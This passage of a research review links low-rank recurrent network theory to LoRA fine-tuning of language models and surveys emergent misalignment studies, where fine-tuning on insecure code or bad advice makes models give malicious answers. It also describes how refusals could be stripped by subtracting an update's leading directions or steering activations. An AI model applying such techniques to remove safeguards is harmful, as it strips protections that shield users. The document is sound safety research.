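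Amplification requires a base network. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), a more recent account of learning, covers only purely low-rank networks and leaves the random part of the connectivity to future work.

### Why a second direction grows so late

At every moment of training, the gradient is a column vector times a row vector, so the total update can exceed rank one only if both vectors change direction. They do, because the growing update changes how activity circulates through the network.

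The case without base weights shows how slowly this adds a second direction. Write a = ẑτ, so that early in training ΔW ≈ a wuᵀ. This update turns the write direction from w to w + au and the read direction from u to u + aw. The gradient is then proportional to

(w + au)(u + aw)ᵀ = wuᵀ + a(wwᵀ + uuᵀ) + a²uwᵀ

Adding up these contributions over the course of training, and keeping the leading part of each term, gives

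ΔW ≈ a wuᵀ + (a²/2)(wwᵀ + uuᵀ) + (a³/3)uwᵀ

This is very nearly a rank-one matrix. The product a(w + au/2)(u + aw/2)ᵀ has the same terms except for the last, where it has a³/4 in place of a³/3. What remains is (a³/12)uwᵀ, so the second singular value is about

ẑ³τ³/12

while the largest singular value grows in proportion to τ. Early in training, doubling the training time roughly doubles the largest singular value and multiplies the second by eight, but the second starts from almost nothing. According to the third-order formulas, when the output reaches its target the second singular value is about 3 percent of the first for a target of 0.5, and about 6 percent for a target of 2. In the simulations, cutting the update to rank one did not increase the error.

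Base weights make more directions available, because vectors such as RᵀRu enter the later terms. Even so, Schuessler and colleagues found that the second singular value grows as the cube of training time, with β²τ in place of τ. The first direction removes the error before the others grow much.

Some tasks cannot be solved using only the directions that the input and output provide. In one example, a linear network had to produce a steady oscillation, with the same vector as both input and output. An oscillation needs a rank of at least two. Without base weights, only one direction was available, so training failed. With g at 0.4 or 0.8, the base weights supplied the missing direction and the network learned the task.

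### A test on language

The tasks so far have only a few inputs and outputs, so Schuessler and colleagues also trained a network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what each unit stores and discards. It had two layers of 256 units, and they trained it on 6,920 sentences of about 20 words each.

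The final weights had full rank and looked much like the initial ones, apart from a few large singular values. When the researchers truncated the weight changes to rank 10 and kept the random initial weights, the network retained its final accuracy. When they truncated the complete weight matrices W instead, they had to keep more than half of the full rank to come close to that accuracy. The rank of a fine-tuned model's weights would therefore reveal little about the rank of what it had learned, so researchers have to subtract the base weights before measuring the rank.

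The result depended on the training settings. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* reports in its supplement that higher learning rates made the loss curve rugged, and the changes then replaced the initial weights and had a much higher effective rank. It adds that other settings, such as a penalty on large weights, may also affect the outcome. Low-rank changes are thus typical of smooth training with small steps, but training without a rank limit does not guarantee them.

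The review task also has only one output, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step. Schuessler and colleagues say that the field needs a measure of task dimension that doesn't depend on a particular network, which could set the minimum rank for a task. Without one, nobody can calculate in advance how many directions it should take to train a model to refuse harmful requests, so the rank of updates in language models has to be measured.

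### How the starting weights affect learning

The structure of the base weights, as well as their strength, affects how much training changes a network. In *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024) gave recurrent networks initial weights of the same norm but different rank. They trained these networks on three decision and memory tasks and on recognizing handwritten digits fed in piece by piece. Networks with low-rank initial weights changed more during training than those with full-rank ones, both in their weights and in how they represented their inputs. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different measure of change.

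Liu and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain why low-rank starting weights tend to change more during training than higher-rank ones. A low-rank starting matrix covers only a few directions, which are probably almost at right angles to the direction a randomly chosen task requires, so the weights have to move further. However, if those few directions already match the task, the network can learn it with little change to its weights.

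A pretrained language model may be closer to this exception than to the random case, because its weights already fit much of the language in the fine-tuning data. If so, small updates would be expected more because of pretraining than because of low-rank theory. The study varied the rank of the initial weights, not the rank of the update, and mentions LoRA only as future work.

Even for a simple task, the solution need not be low-dimensional. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained linear networks to keep a gradually fading memory of a noisy input. This takes one slow mode of activity, which corresponds to one eigenvalue near 1. When the initial recurrent weights were small, training moved a single eigenvalue out of the disk formed by the eigenvalues of the random weights and toward the required value. When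 the disk already contained that value, the recurrent weights barely changed. With a disk of radius 0.98 and a required value of 0.7, none of the eigenvalues moved visibly, and the network combined activity patterns it already had.

Bordelon and colleagues also describe a very different solution, a long chain in which each unit passes activity to the next. The chain uses many dimensions, and with enough units it can make the error as small as desired. Gradient descent from small random weights finds the solution with one outlier, but the task allows both. If low rank turned out to make safety training fragile, training methods that reach a different solution might therefore be possible.

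### The same few directions throughout learning

The final update can have low rank even if training built up other directions along the way and later removed them. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023) studied the whole course of learning by stacking the weight matrices from successive trials into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. If this tensor has low rank, the weights on every trial are a combination of the same few rank-one matrices, and only the strengths of those matrices change from trial to trial.

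In one experiment, a network learned to push a simulated hand toward a target. Initial training changed the weights by a matrix of rank 3. The researchers then added a sideways force that grew with the hand's speed, retrained the network for 100 trials, removed the force and continued training for another 100 trials. Two fixed rank-one matrices, scaled by varying amounts, accounted for the weight changes in this second stage.

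Those two matrices lay in a different subspace from the changes made during initial training. The network therefore adapted to the force mainly by adding to what it had learned rather than reworking it. This resembles fine-tuning after pretraining, although the second task here was a small variation on the first.

Pellegrino and colleagues also fitted such a model to motor cortex recordings from macaques that learned to reach against a similar force. With five components, the model performed as well as one whose weights could change freely from trial to trial. However, weight changes explained only about 5 percent of the variance in the recordings, which weakens this evidence. When the force disappeared, only some components returned to their earlier strength.

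Their mathematical results cover finite and nonlinear networks, which the 2020 derivation did not. In any such network, the gradient is a sum over time of products of the activity and an error signal that runs backward from the output. If either the activity or the error signal stays within a few directions, so does the gradient. In their simulations, the singular values of both fell off roughly exponentially, even when the network was chaotic, and those of the error signal generally fell fastest with smooth activation functions such as tanh. For a linear network with one input, one output and no initial connections, they prove that the rank cannot exceed two, which agrees with the calculation above.

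### Abrupt learning from gradual weight changes

Networks trained on memory tasks often don't improve for a long time and then learn suddenly. Schuessler and colleagues suggest that plateaus in their own training curves reflect changes such as the appearance of new steady states. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) shows that sudden learning doesn't require such changes.

Their simplest model has one activity variable κ and one trainable number s:

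dκ/dt = s + κ²

When s is slightly above zero, κ starts at zero, rises slowly for a long time and then rises sharply at time π/(2√s). The slow stretch is called a ghost because it is left over from a steady state that exists only when s is zero or negative. The task is to keep an output off until time T and then switch it on, and the error is how long the output is wrong. The best value of s is π²/(4T²), which puts the sharp rise at T.

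For T = 100, the researchers started s at ten times its best value. Working through their equations with a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, training takes about 1,530 steps:

| Share of training completed | s, relative to its best value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 68 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 64 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 43 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Almost two thirds of the improvement comes in the last 5 percent of training. But s stays positive throughout, so no steady state appears or disappears.

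The same model explains why training can fail. If a step is too large, s falls below a quarter of its best value and the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes to s then don't affect the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The largest usable learning rate is proportional to T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay T reduces it by a factor of 32.

Dinc and colleagues found ghosts in trained networks of rank one, rank two and full rank. A rank-two network trained to remember a cue and respond after a delay improved in two jumps. During the first, new steady states appeared that allowed the network to distinguish the cues. During the second, the network developed ghosts that held back its response until the delay ended. A sudden change in a model's behavior during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an eigenvalue has crossed a threshold, and researchers would have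 to examine the weights or activity to check whether one has.

Rank also affected how reliably the networks learned. Rank one is enough to solve the delayed switching task, but when the researchers trained networks of ranks 1 to 100 with a high learning rate, only a few succeeded, and all of those had a rank of at least 10. A network may therefore need more directions to learn a behavior reliably than to perform it, so a developer may need to allow a higher rank during training than the functional rank of the finished update.

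## The case that the theory carries over to fine-tuned language models

The recurrent theory and LoRA both add a low-rank term to a large fixed matrix. If the similarity goes beyond notation, the theory could explain why a small update is enough to add or remove a model's refusals, and when one would fail.

### Matching the parts

| Recurrent theory | Language model with a rank-one adapter |
|---|---|
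| Random connectivity J | Pretrained weights W₀ |
| Rank-one term m nᵀ/N | LoRA product BA |
| κ, the activity along m that the term produces | The number Ax that the adapter computes |
| Overlap of an external input with n | Overlap of a prompt's activations with the row A |

The closest match to κ is the single number z that a rank-one adapter computes from its input. *Mixture of Latent Recursions for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes LoRA as compressing a layer's input x into r numbers, z = Ax, which B then maps to the output. At rank one, z scales the write direction just as κ scales m in a recurrent network. LoRA also multiplies BA by a fixed factor, α/r, so α sets the strength of the whole update.

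The formulas match for a single matrix, but a rank-one recurrent network has only one κ. Llama-3.1-8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so rank-one LoRA on all of them computes 224 numbers for every token (a word fragment). The whole model would behave like a rank-one network only if these numbers rose and fell together, which LoRA does not guarantee.

The theory could also explain behavior that appears only on some prompts. Like a rank-one term whose m and n are at right angles, an adapter responds only to inputs that overlap its read direction, n. A safety update could work this way if harmful requests share a component that harmless ones lack and training aligns n with it.

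Refusals of this kind would be easy to cancel without changing the rest of the model. If the safety update adds m(n·x) to a layer's output, a later update of −m nᵀ removes the addition on every prompt, and an update of −0.8 m nᵀ leaves a fifth of it.

The mapping is only useful if experiments on language models could contradict it. Five predictions follow from the results on recurrent networks.

### Prediction: updates have low functional rank without a rank limit

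*The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* reports that networks kept their trained behavior when the researchers cut the update to 10 directions or fewer, even though training could change every connection. If language models are similar, cutting a full fine-tuning update to a few directions per matrix should preserve most of the new behavior. Balzano and colleagues show updates with a few dominant singular values in four types of image network, including a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Those networks were trained from scratch, so the results don't establish that fine-tuning updates have the same structure.

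If the prediction is right, LoRA should be enough for safety training, but the training might also be easier to remove. Someone with the weights from before and after safety training could compute the difference, keep its leading directions and subtract them from the final weights. Someone with only the final weights would have to find those directions by fine-tuning, but there would be only a few.

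*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) supports part of the prediction. LoRA was enough to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests, but training the full model for the same purpose produced relatively high-rank changes across its layers. These high-rank changes don't yet contradict the prediction, because functional rank counts only the directions that the behavior depends on. The decisive test would be to truncate the full update to low rank and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

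### Prediction: effects appear past a critical strength

Suppose someone multiplies a finished update by a factor between 0 and 1. In a single matrix, the update's contribution shrinks in proportion. In a recurrent network, the overlap shrinks in proportion, but the activity does not. For the earlier example in which all units are alike and the full update has an overlap of 2, the steady states are as follows:

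| Share of the update applied | Overlap | Input to each unit in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 62.5% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.92 |

The first half of the update has no effect, and the next eighth produces almost half of the final effect. Researchers can run the same test on a language model by varying α after training.

If safety training works like this, some models could be close to losing its effects without any visible sign. Suppose a refusal requires an input of at least 0.5. Networks with overlaps of 1.1 and 2 would then both refuse. Weakening the update by 10 percent would lower the first overlap to 0.99, and the activity would die out. The second overlap would fall to 1.8, and that network would still refuse. Counting refusals before the change would not show which network had the larger margin. Likewise, a harmful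 update could have no visible effect until it was strong enough to remove the refusals altogether.

This is the most distinctive of the five predictions, because low rank by itself does not imply a threshold. Evidence about the timing of learning is at most suggestive. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that rank-one LoRA learns directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. But the ghost mechanism in the previous section also produces sudden learning, without any change in stability, so a test of this prediction has to vary the strength of the update directly.

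### Prediction: a few directions carry the behavior

The theory limits the network's activity as well as the rank of its weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that a rank-one network's average response to one steady input lies in the plane spanned by m and the input pattern. The rest of the activity comes from the random connections. The update therefore affects the output only through activity along m.

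In a language model, removing the component along m from the activations should then eliminate the new behavior, even with the weights unchanged. Adding activity along m to the original model should produce the behavior without fine-tuning. A developer could strengthen refusals by adding a vector along m while the model runs, or monitor activity along that direction to check that the safeguard is working. Anyone who controls the model's activations could use the same direction to switch the safeguard off.

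*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a LoRA update trained on insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated on a misalignment direction as expected by chance. But the direction already existed in the model, so the result fits at least as well with the rival view that fine-tuning steers existing features.

### Prediction: an update works only with its own base weights

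The shuffle test showed that a trained update to a recurrent network depends on the particular base weights it was trained with. An adapter trained on one language model should therefore fail when moved to a separately pretrained one.

That result alone would be weak evidence. Two separately pretrained models may store the same feature in different directions, so almost any theory predicts that the adapter would fail. Partial changes to the base weights are more informative, because the theory predicts a gradual drop in output that depends on how well the update still fits the base. In the linear model with g = 0.6, new base weights with a correlation of 0.5 to the old ones lower the output by 39 percent, about two thirds of the drop from a complete shuffle.

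If this holds for language models, developers couldn't copy a safety update from one model family to another and would have to train a new one for each. An adapter that removes refusals wouldn't transfer between families either. But it should still work on lightly modified versions of the model it was trained on, so a minor revision of the weights would not disable adapters already in circulation.

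### Prediction: models that behave alike can respond differently to further training

*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* separates the quantities that determine a network's behavior from those that affect only how it learns. The simplest case is a linear rank-one network with four vectors, for input, reading, writing and output. Four of the six overlaps between pairs of these vectors determine everything the network does. The other two overlaps and the lengths of the four vectors affect the next step of training but not the network's output.

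The researchers built two networks with the same four visible overlaps but different invisible quantities. The networks' outputs were identical, even with noise added to the inputs. When the researchers then trained both on a new task, only one stalled on a long plateau.

LoRA has a simple version of this effect. Take an adapter with a single number in each factor, so that the update is the product ba. If g is the slope of the error with respect to the product, one small step of gradient descent changes the product by

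−ηg(a² + b²)

where η is the learning rate. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.25, b = 4 both give a product of 1, so the two models behave identically. But a² + b² is 2 in one case and about 16 in the other, so the second adapter changes eight times as fast. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes this particular difference, although similar ones can remain wherever a network multiplies two trained matrices in sequence.

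The invisible quantities can also retain information about earlier training. The researchers trained 20 nonlinear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained them all on the same third task. After they added a little noise to the measurements, they could no longer identify a network's first task from the visible overlaps, but they could from the invisible ones. Linear networks trained with very small steps did not retain this information. When such a network was retrained on an earlier task, its invisible quantities returned to their earlier values, unless the training targets were noisy or a different optimizer was used.

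For safety training, this means two models could refuse exactly the same requests but lose those refusals at very different rates with further fine-tuning. The same could be true of a single model before someone removes its safety training and after they restore it. Tests of current behavior would miss the difference, so evaluators would have to fine-tune a copy of the model to measure how resistant its refusals are. The theory does not predict which training history makes a model more resistant.

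### An exact theory of LoRA in an attention layer

The closest counterpart to the recurrent theory for transformers comes from Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*. They study one attention layer, in which each token gathers information from the others according to a table of scores. If xₐ and x_b are the vectors of two tokens and D is their length, the score before centering is

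xₐᵀ(S + wwᵀ)x_b / D

Here S is a full-rank matrix from pretraining and wwᵀ is a rank-one update. The update changes the score of each pair of tokens by the product of their dot products with w. It therefore changes which tokens exchange information, whereas the rank-one term in a recurrent network adds a fixed pattern to the activity.

During pretraining, the layer learns S from a large dataset. During fine-tuning, S stays frozen and the layer learns only w, from a much smaller dataset. The correct answers come from a hidden "teacher" layer of the same form, with its own matrix S* and vector w*. By construction, the fine-tuning task differs from the pretraining task by a rank-one term.

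When D is very large, a few averages determine the errors on both tasks, just as κ and Δ describe a recurrent network. For pretraining, the main averages are Q (the size of the learned matrix), Q₀ (the size of the teacher's matrix) and M (the alignment between the two). Simulations with D between 150 and 10,000 agreed well with the theory.

Pretraining affects the update through one combination of these averages. For a linear attention function, errors in S act on the fine-tuning task like random noise with variance

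Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q

where Δ is the noise in the pretraining data. Take Δ = 0.5 and Q₀ = 2. Without pretraining, Q and M are zero and the effective noise is 2.25. With Q = M = 1 it falls to 1.25, with Q = M = 1.8 to 0.45, and with perfect pretraining to 0.25. Less noise means that fine-tuning needs fewer examples to reach the same error. For the softmax function that real attention uses, the formula is no longer exact but still captures most of the effect.

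The theory also explains why fine-tuning needs less data than pretraining. The vector w has D unknown numbers and the matrix S has on the order of D², so the number of examples needed is proportional to D for fine-tuning and to D² for pretraining. In one of the paper's settings, pretraining used 0.1 × D² sequences and fine-tuning used 3 × D. At D = 4,096, that would be about 1.7 million sequences for pretraining and about 12,000 for fine-tuning.

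If refusals depend on a rank-one term, both adding and removing them should take little data. But this argument rests only on the number of unknowns and doesn't require feedback. It also assumes that the desired change has rank one, which is what needs explaining for safety training.

Two of the five predictions do not hold in this model. The update has no critical strength below which it is harmless. It acts as extra noise on the original pretraining task, and with a linear attention function, the error it adds grows with the square of its strength, so an update at half strength adds a quarter of the error.

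The update also does not depend on the particular base weights. Duranthon and colleagues show that the overlap between w and S shrinks in proportion to 1/√D and vanishes in a large model. The update would work just as well with a different matrix that had the same Q and M, although replacing S with a worse match for the teacher would still increase the error.

### Whether an update aligns with its base weights

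A second exact theory leads to the opposite conclusion about the base weights. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network that learns one task with ordinary training and a second with LoRA. The overlaps between the adapter and the frozen weights appear directly in the equations and affect the error on both tasks.

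The models differ in how many directions the base weights span. In the two-layer network, the first layer has a small, fixed number of hidden units, 10 in most simulations, so its weights span only a few directions and an adapter can align with them. In the attention layer, the pretrained matrix spans a number of directions proportional to D, so no single vector overlaps much with the whole. A language model's pretrained weights could have both a few strong directions and a broad remainder. Researchers can measure which part an update uses, and that would determine whether the update depends on its base.

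The two-layer model also shows that the damage an update does depends on more than its rank. LoRA disturbed the first task less than full fine-tuning did if the hidden units had not yet specialized in that task, but just as much if they had. Once the rank reached the number of features in the new task, increasing it further brought no more benefit and caused more forgetting. Forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar, because they shared directions but used them differently.

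Freezing the hidden units that mattered most for the first task reduced forgetting considerably, and an 18-layer image network showed the same pattern. If safety training behaves like the first task, a customer's harmless fine-tuning would be most dangerous when it uses the same directions as refusals, and protecting those directions would help more than limiting the rank. Marchetta and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to large models.

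### One matrix applied repeatedly, or many in sequence

The most serious objection to the mapping is that a transformer has no single matrix that acts repeatedly on its own output. In a recurrent network, this feedback is what lets a small change have a large effect. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* notes that a linear network's output grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1, so the result can't be described as a small correction to the old behavior. In a transformer, each layer has its own matrices, and the output of one matrix usually goes into a different one. The eigenvalues of a single matrix therefore have no special meaning, but its singular values still limit how much it can amplify an input.

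One reply is that depth can partly substitute for repetition. Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to a shared running vector. Suppose the fine-tuning update in every layer reads the activity along one common direction and adds 5 percent of it back along that direction. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, that activity grows by a factor of 1.05³², or about 4.8, over 32 layers. At 10 percent it grows by a factor of about 21, so doubling the strength of the update more than quadruples the growth factor.

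This growth is steep but has no critical point, because activity passes through a fixed number of layers and then stops. The growth also requires the layers to use a common direction. If each layer wrote to a direction that no later layer read, the contributions would add without compounding.

The other reply is that a transformer does have feedback when it generates text, because it uses the same weights to compute each new token from all the earlier ones. A model that has begun to refuse or comply is likely to continue, which resembles a network with two stable states. A small update that changes the first few words could therefore change the whole answer.

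A language model feeds each token it generates back in as input, but this feedback differs from the feedback in the theory. At each step, the model reduces its output to a single token, although it also keeps some intermediate results from earlier tokens. Whether this loop amplifies a small change depends on the entire model, so the eigenvalues of one updated matrix are not enough to predict it.

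Sudden changes could also come from how a model chooses tokens, because it converts scores into probabilities with a steep function. If refusing and complying are the only two options, moving the score for refusing from 3 points below the score for complying to 3 points above it raises the probability of refusal from 5 to 95 percent. An update that shifts the scores in proportion to its strength would therefore still produce an abrupt change in refusals. To find evidence for a critical strength, researchers need to look for a threshold in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers.

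### Pretrained weights are not random

The recurrent theory assumes random base weights, whereas pretrained weights are highly structured. The outlier equation still holds, because the determinant lemma behind it applies to any matrix J as long as λ is not an eigenvalue of J. Only the shortcuts, such as the disk of radius g and the formula for the smallest destabilizing change, require randomness. With pretrained weights, however, the equation would matter only where a square matrix acts on its own output.

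Structure in the base weights can also reverse a result. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) note that earlier mathematical work on LoRA typically treated pretrained weights as random or unstructured. In their model, the correct answer depends on one hidden direction in the data. Pretraining supplies a fraction μ of that direction, and a rank-one update has to supply the rest.

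Two numbers describe the training, the strength of the update and its overlap with the hidden direction. Both start near zero, and each needs the other in order to grow. For a linear network, their equations give an early growth rate of

(√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1)/2

in suitable units of time. At μ = 0.5 the rate is about 0.21, and at μ = 0.9 it is about 0.0099, so the better-pretrained network learns the remainder about 21 times more slowly. In the recurrent networks of the previous section, stronger base weights made learning faster.

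The better-pretrained network also starts with a much smaller error, so slow progress matters less. But Nwemadji and colleagues found that vision transformers with more pretraining, though more accurate on the original images, ended up less accurate on a new set after LoRA. The recurrent theory's results about learning speed therefore do not automatically carry over to structured weights.

These models support the theory's general approach, since a few overlaps can describe what a low-rank update does even when the base weights are structured. But the laws governing these overlaps depend on the architecture, and the threshold at an overlap of 1 is specific to networks with feedback.

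### A link by inference

No published paper appears to derive results about safety training from low-rank recurrent theory. The connection is an inference from similar equations.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest derivation for safety. It starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and aims to explain why fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakens refusals. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its safe behavior is sensitive to 1,000 directions in the space of those weights. A random update would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so it should do almost no harm.

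Their explanation is that the curvature of the loss bends the path of training toward the sensitive directions, even if training begins at right angles to them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the training time. Early in fine-tuning, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by at least 16.

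Like the recurrent theory, Springer and colleagues argue that a few directions control the behavior. However, their sensitive directions lie in the space of all the weights together, and their argument requires neither a low-rank update nor feedback. In their account, the damage starts very small and accelerates, with no critical strength. In a recurrent network at rest, by contrast, an update below the critical strength leaves no lasting activity.

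## The case that fine-tuning steers features the model already has

The recurrent theory starts from random base weights, which do nothing useful until training changes them. Pretrained weights, however, already produce many kinds of text, including harmful text. On the second view, a rank-one update works because it only strengthens a behavior that pretraining has already built. If so, explaining why one direction is enough doesn't require a theory of network dynamics.

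A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents some property of the text and affects what the model writes next. Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. Suppose activity along a direction p already causes later layers to produce text like a malicious speaker's. An update that adds m(n·x) to a layer's output then only has to produce activity along p, and doesn't need to contain any information about how such a speaker talks.

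### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

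Most later studies use the same scoring method. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment is not simply the loss of safety training.

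Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Rewards carry so little information that the model could hardly have learned a new character in detail from them. The researchers suggest that the reward may have drawn on something the model already represented.

### Nine rank-one adapters

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice using only nine rank-one adapters, after which about 11 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Each adapter changed the output matrix of one layer's feedforward block, which adds its output to the running vector that all layers share.

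The researchers recorded how much each of the nine adapters added along its write direction while the model answered questions, and trained simple classifiers on these measurements. Six adapters helped distinguish misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical topics. Two others separated medical misalignment from the rest. Steering the model with subsets of the adapters supported the same division, since the six produced general misalignment and the two produced bad medical advice.

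The initial classifiers were only 60 to 69 percent accurate, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so this specialization is far from complete. But it shows that the model learned something narrow as well as something general.

### A direction that works across fine-tuned models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also calculated a misalignment direction for each layer by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. When they added this direction at one middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50 percent of its answers became misaligned. Removing it from the nine-adapter model, layer by layer, reduced misaligned answers from 11.25 percent to zero.

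Removing a direction taken from the nine-adapter medical model reduced misalignment in a second model, which had been fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports using 336 adapters of rank 32. The second model's misaligned answers fell from 20.2 to 4.5 percent. The two models differed in their training data and in the number and rank of their adapters, so this result would be surprising if each update had created its own direction from nothing.

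The smallest case complicates this argument. One rank-one adapter on one layer is enough to misalign the model, but its write direction is almost at right angles to the misalignment direction that was so effective in the other experiments. The cosine similarity between them is only 0.04. Two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014, since the model's vectors have 5,120 entries.

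Part of the explanation is that the shared component, though small, has a large effect on misalignment. It makes up only 0.04², or 0.16 percent, of the write vector's squared length, but deleting it from the adapter reduced misalignment by 30 percent. Removing the same direction from all activity at that layer reduced misalignment by 76 percent.

Later layers also appear to turn the two directions into similar activity. When the researchers steered the model with each vector separately, the downstream changes reached a cosine similarity of 0.42. The simplest version of the feature view, in which the update adds the feature itself, is therefore wrong for this adapter. The adapter adds a different direction, and the pretrained layers after it produce part of the effect.

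Misalignment directions may also be less universal than the sports result suggests. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. After correction for the directions in which activations vary most anyway, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated training on the same code data gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

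Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, but removing the code direction didn't reduce its misaligned answers. The medical model was fully fine-tuned, whereas the 14B models all used LoRA, so either model size or training method could explain why the results differ.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could fit the medical data perfectly by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally elsewhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, 2026) argue that training instead produces misalignment across topics because that general solution is easier to find. It is more efficient and stable than the narrow one by their measures, and it reaches a lower training loss.

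We can see how a general update could be more efficient, in the sense of needing a smaller norm, from the formula m(n·x). Suppose the activation for each prompt is a component c that all prompts share plus a component t for its topic, at right angles to c and to every other topic. Let c have length 3 and t length 1. The training prompts are all medical, and n has length one:

| Read direction n | Response to medical prompts | Response to other prompts |
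|---|---|---|
| Along c + t | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| Along t only | 1 | 0 |

The narrow update would have to be 3.16 times as large to have the same effect on the training data. The general update carries 90 percent of its effect over to other topics, and no training example penalizes this.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No run matched the others' training loss with clearly less broad misalignment, as some should have if training could settle into a narrower solution. This is only modest support, because changing the schedule is a weak way to search for another solution.

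Their second result fits the feature view more directly. Fine-tuned models misbehave on some questions much more than on others. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores after fine-tuning using only the activations each question produced beforehand. Which questions trigger misbehavior therefore depends partly on the original model.

Another test is whether misalignment helps with the training task. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* measures how the loss on code examples changes when the researchers steer the chat model toward the misalignment direction before fine-tuning. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 for the misalignment direction and about zero for a random direction, so steering toward misalignment makes insecure code easier to predict. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so about 70 percent of the benefit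 is not specific to insecure code.

In the same study, describing the insecure code during training as part of a legitimate security exercise reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 percent to zero. The description offers an explanation for the insecure code other than a malicious character.

### Personas learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search GPT-4o for the features behind the effect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained theirs on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data so it could pick up directions that pretraining had produced, and it found 2.1 million of them.

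The researchers took the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

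Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more likely. Each character also has its own way of behaving on other topics, so the model's behavior changes there too. In one example, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

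Different features produced different kinds of misalignment. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. The insecure-code model had a different mix of active features from the bad-advice models, and it misbehaved differently. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features associated with a helpful assistant reduce misalignment.

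Monitoring the toxic persona feature could give early warning of misalignment. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model showed no misalignment in tests. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent.

The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. We would expect a quick reversal if fine-tuning had only raised the activity of existing features, although this result doesn't rule out other explanations.

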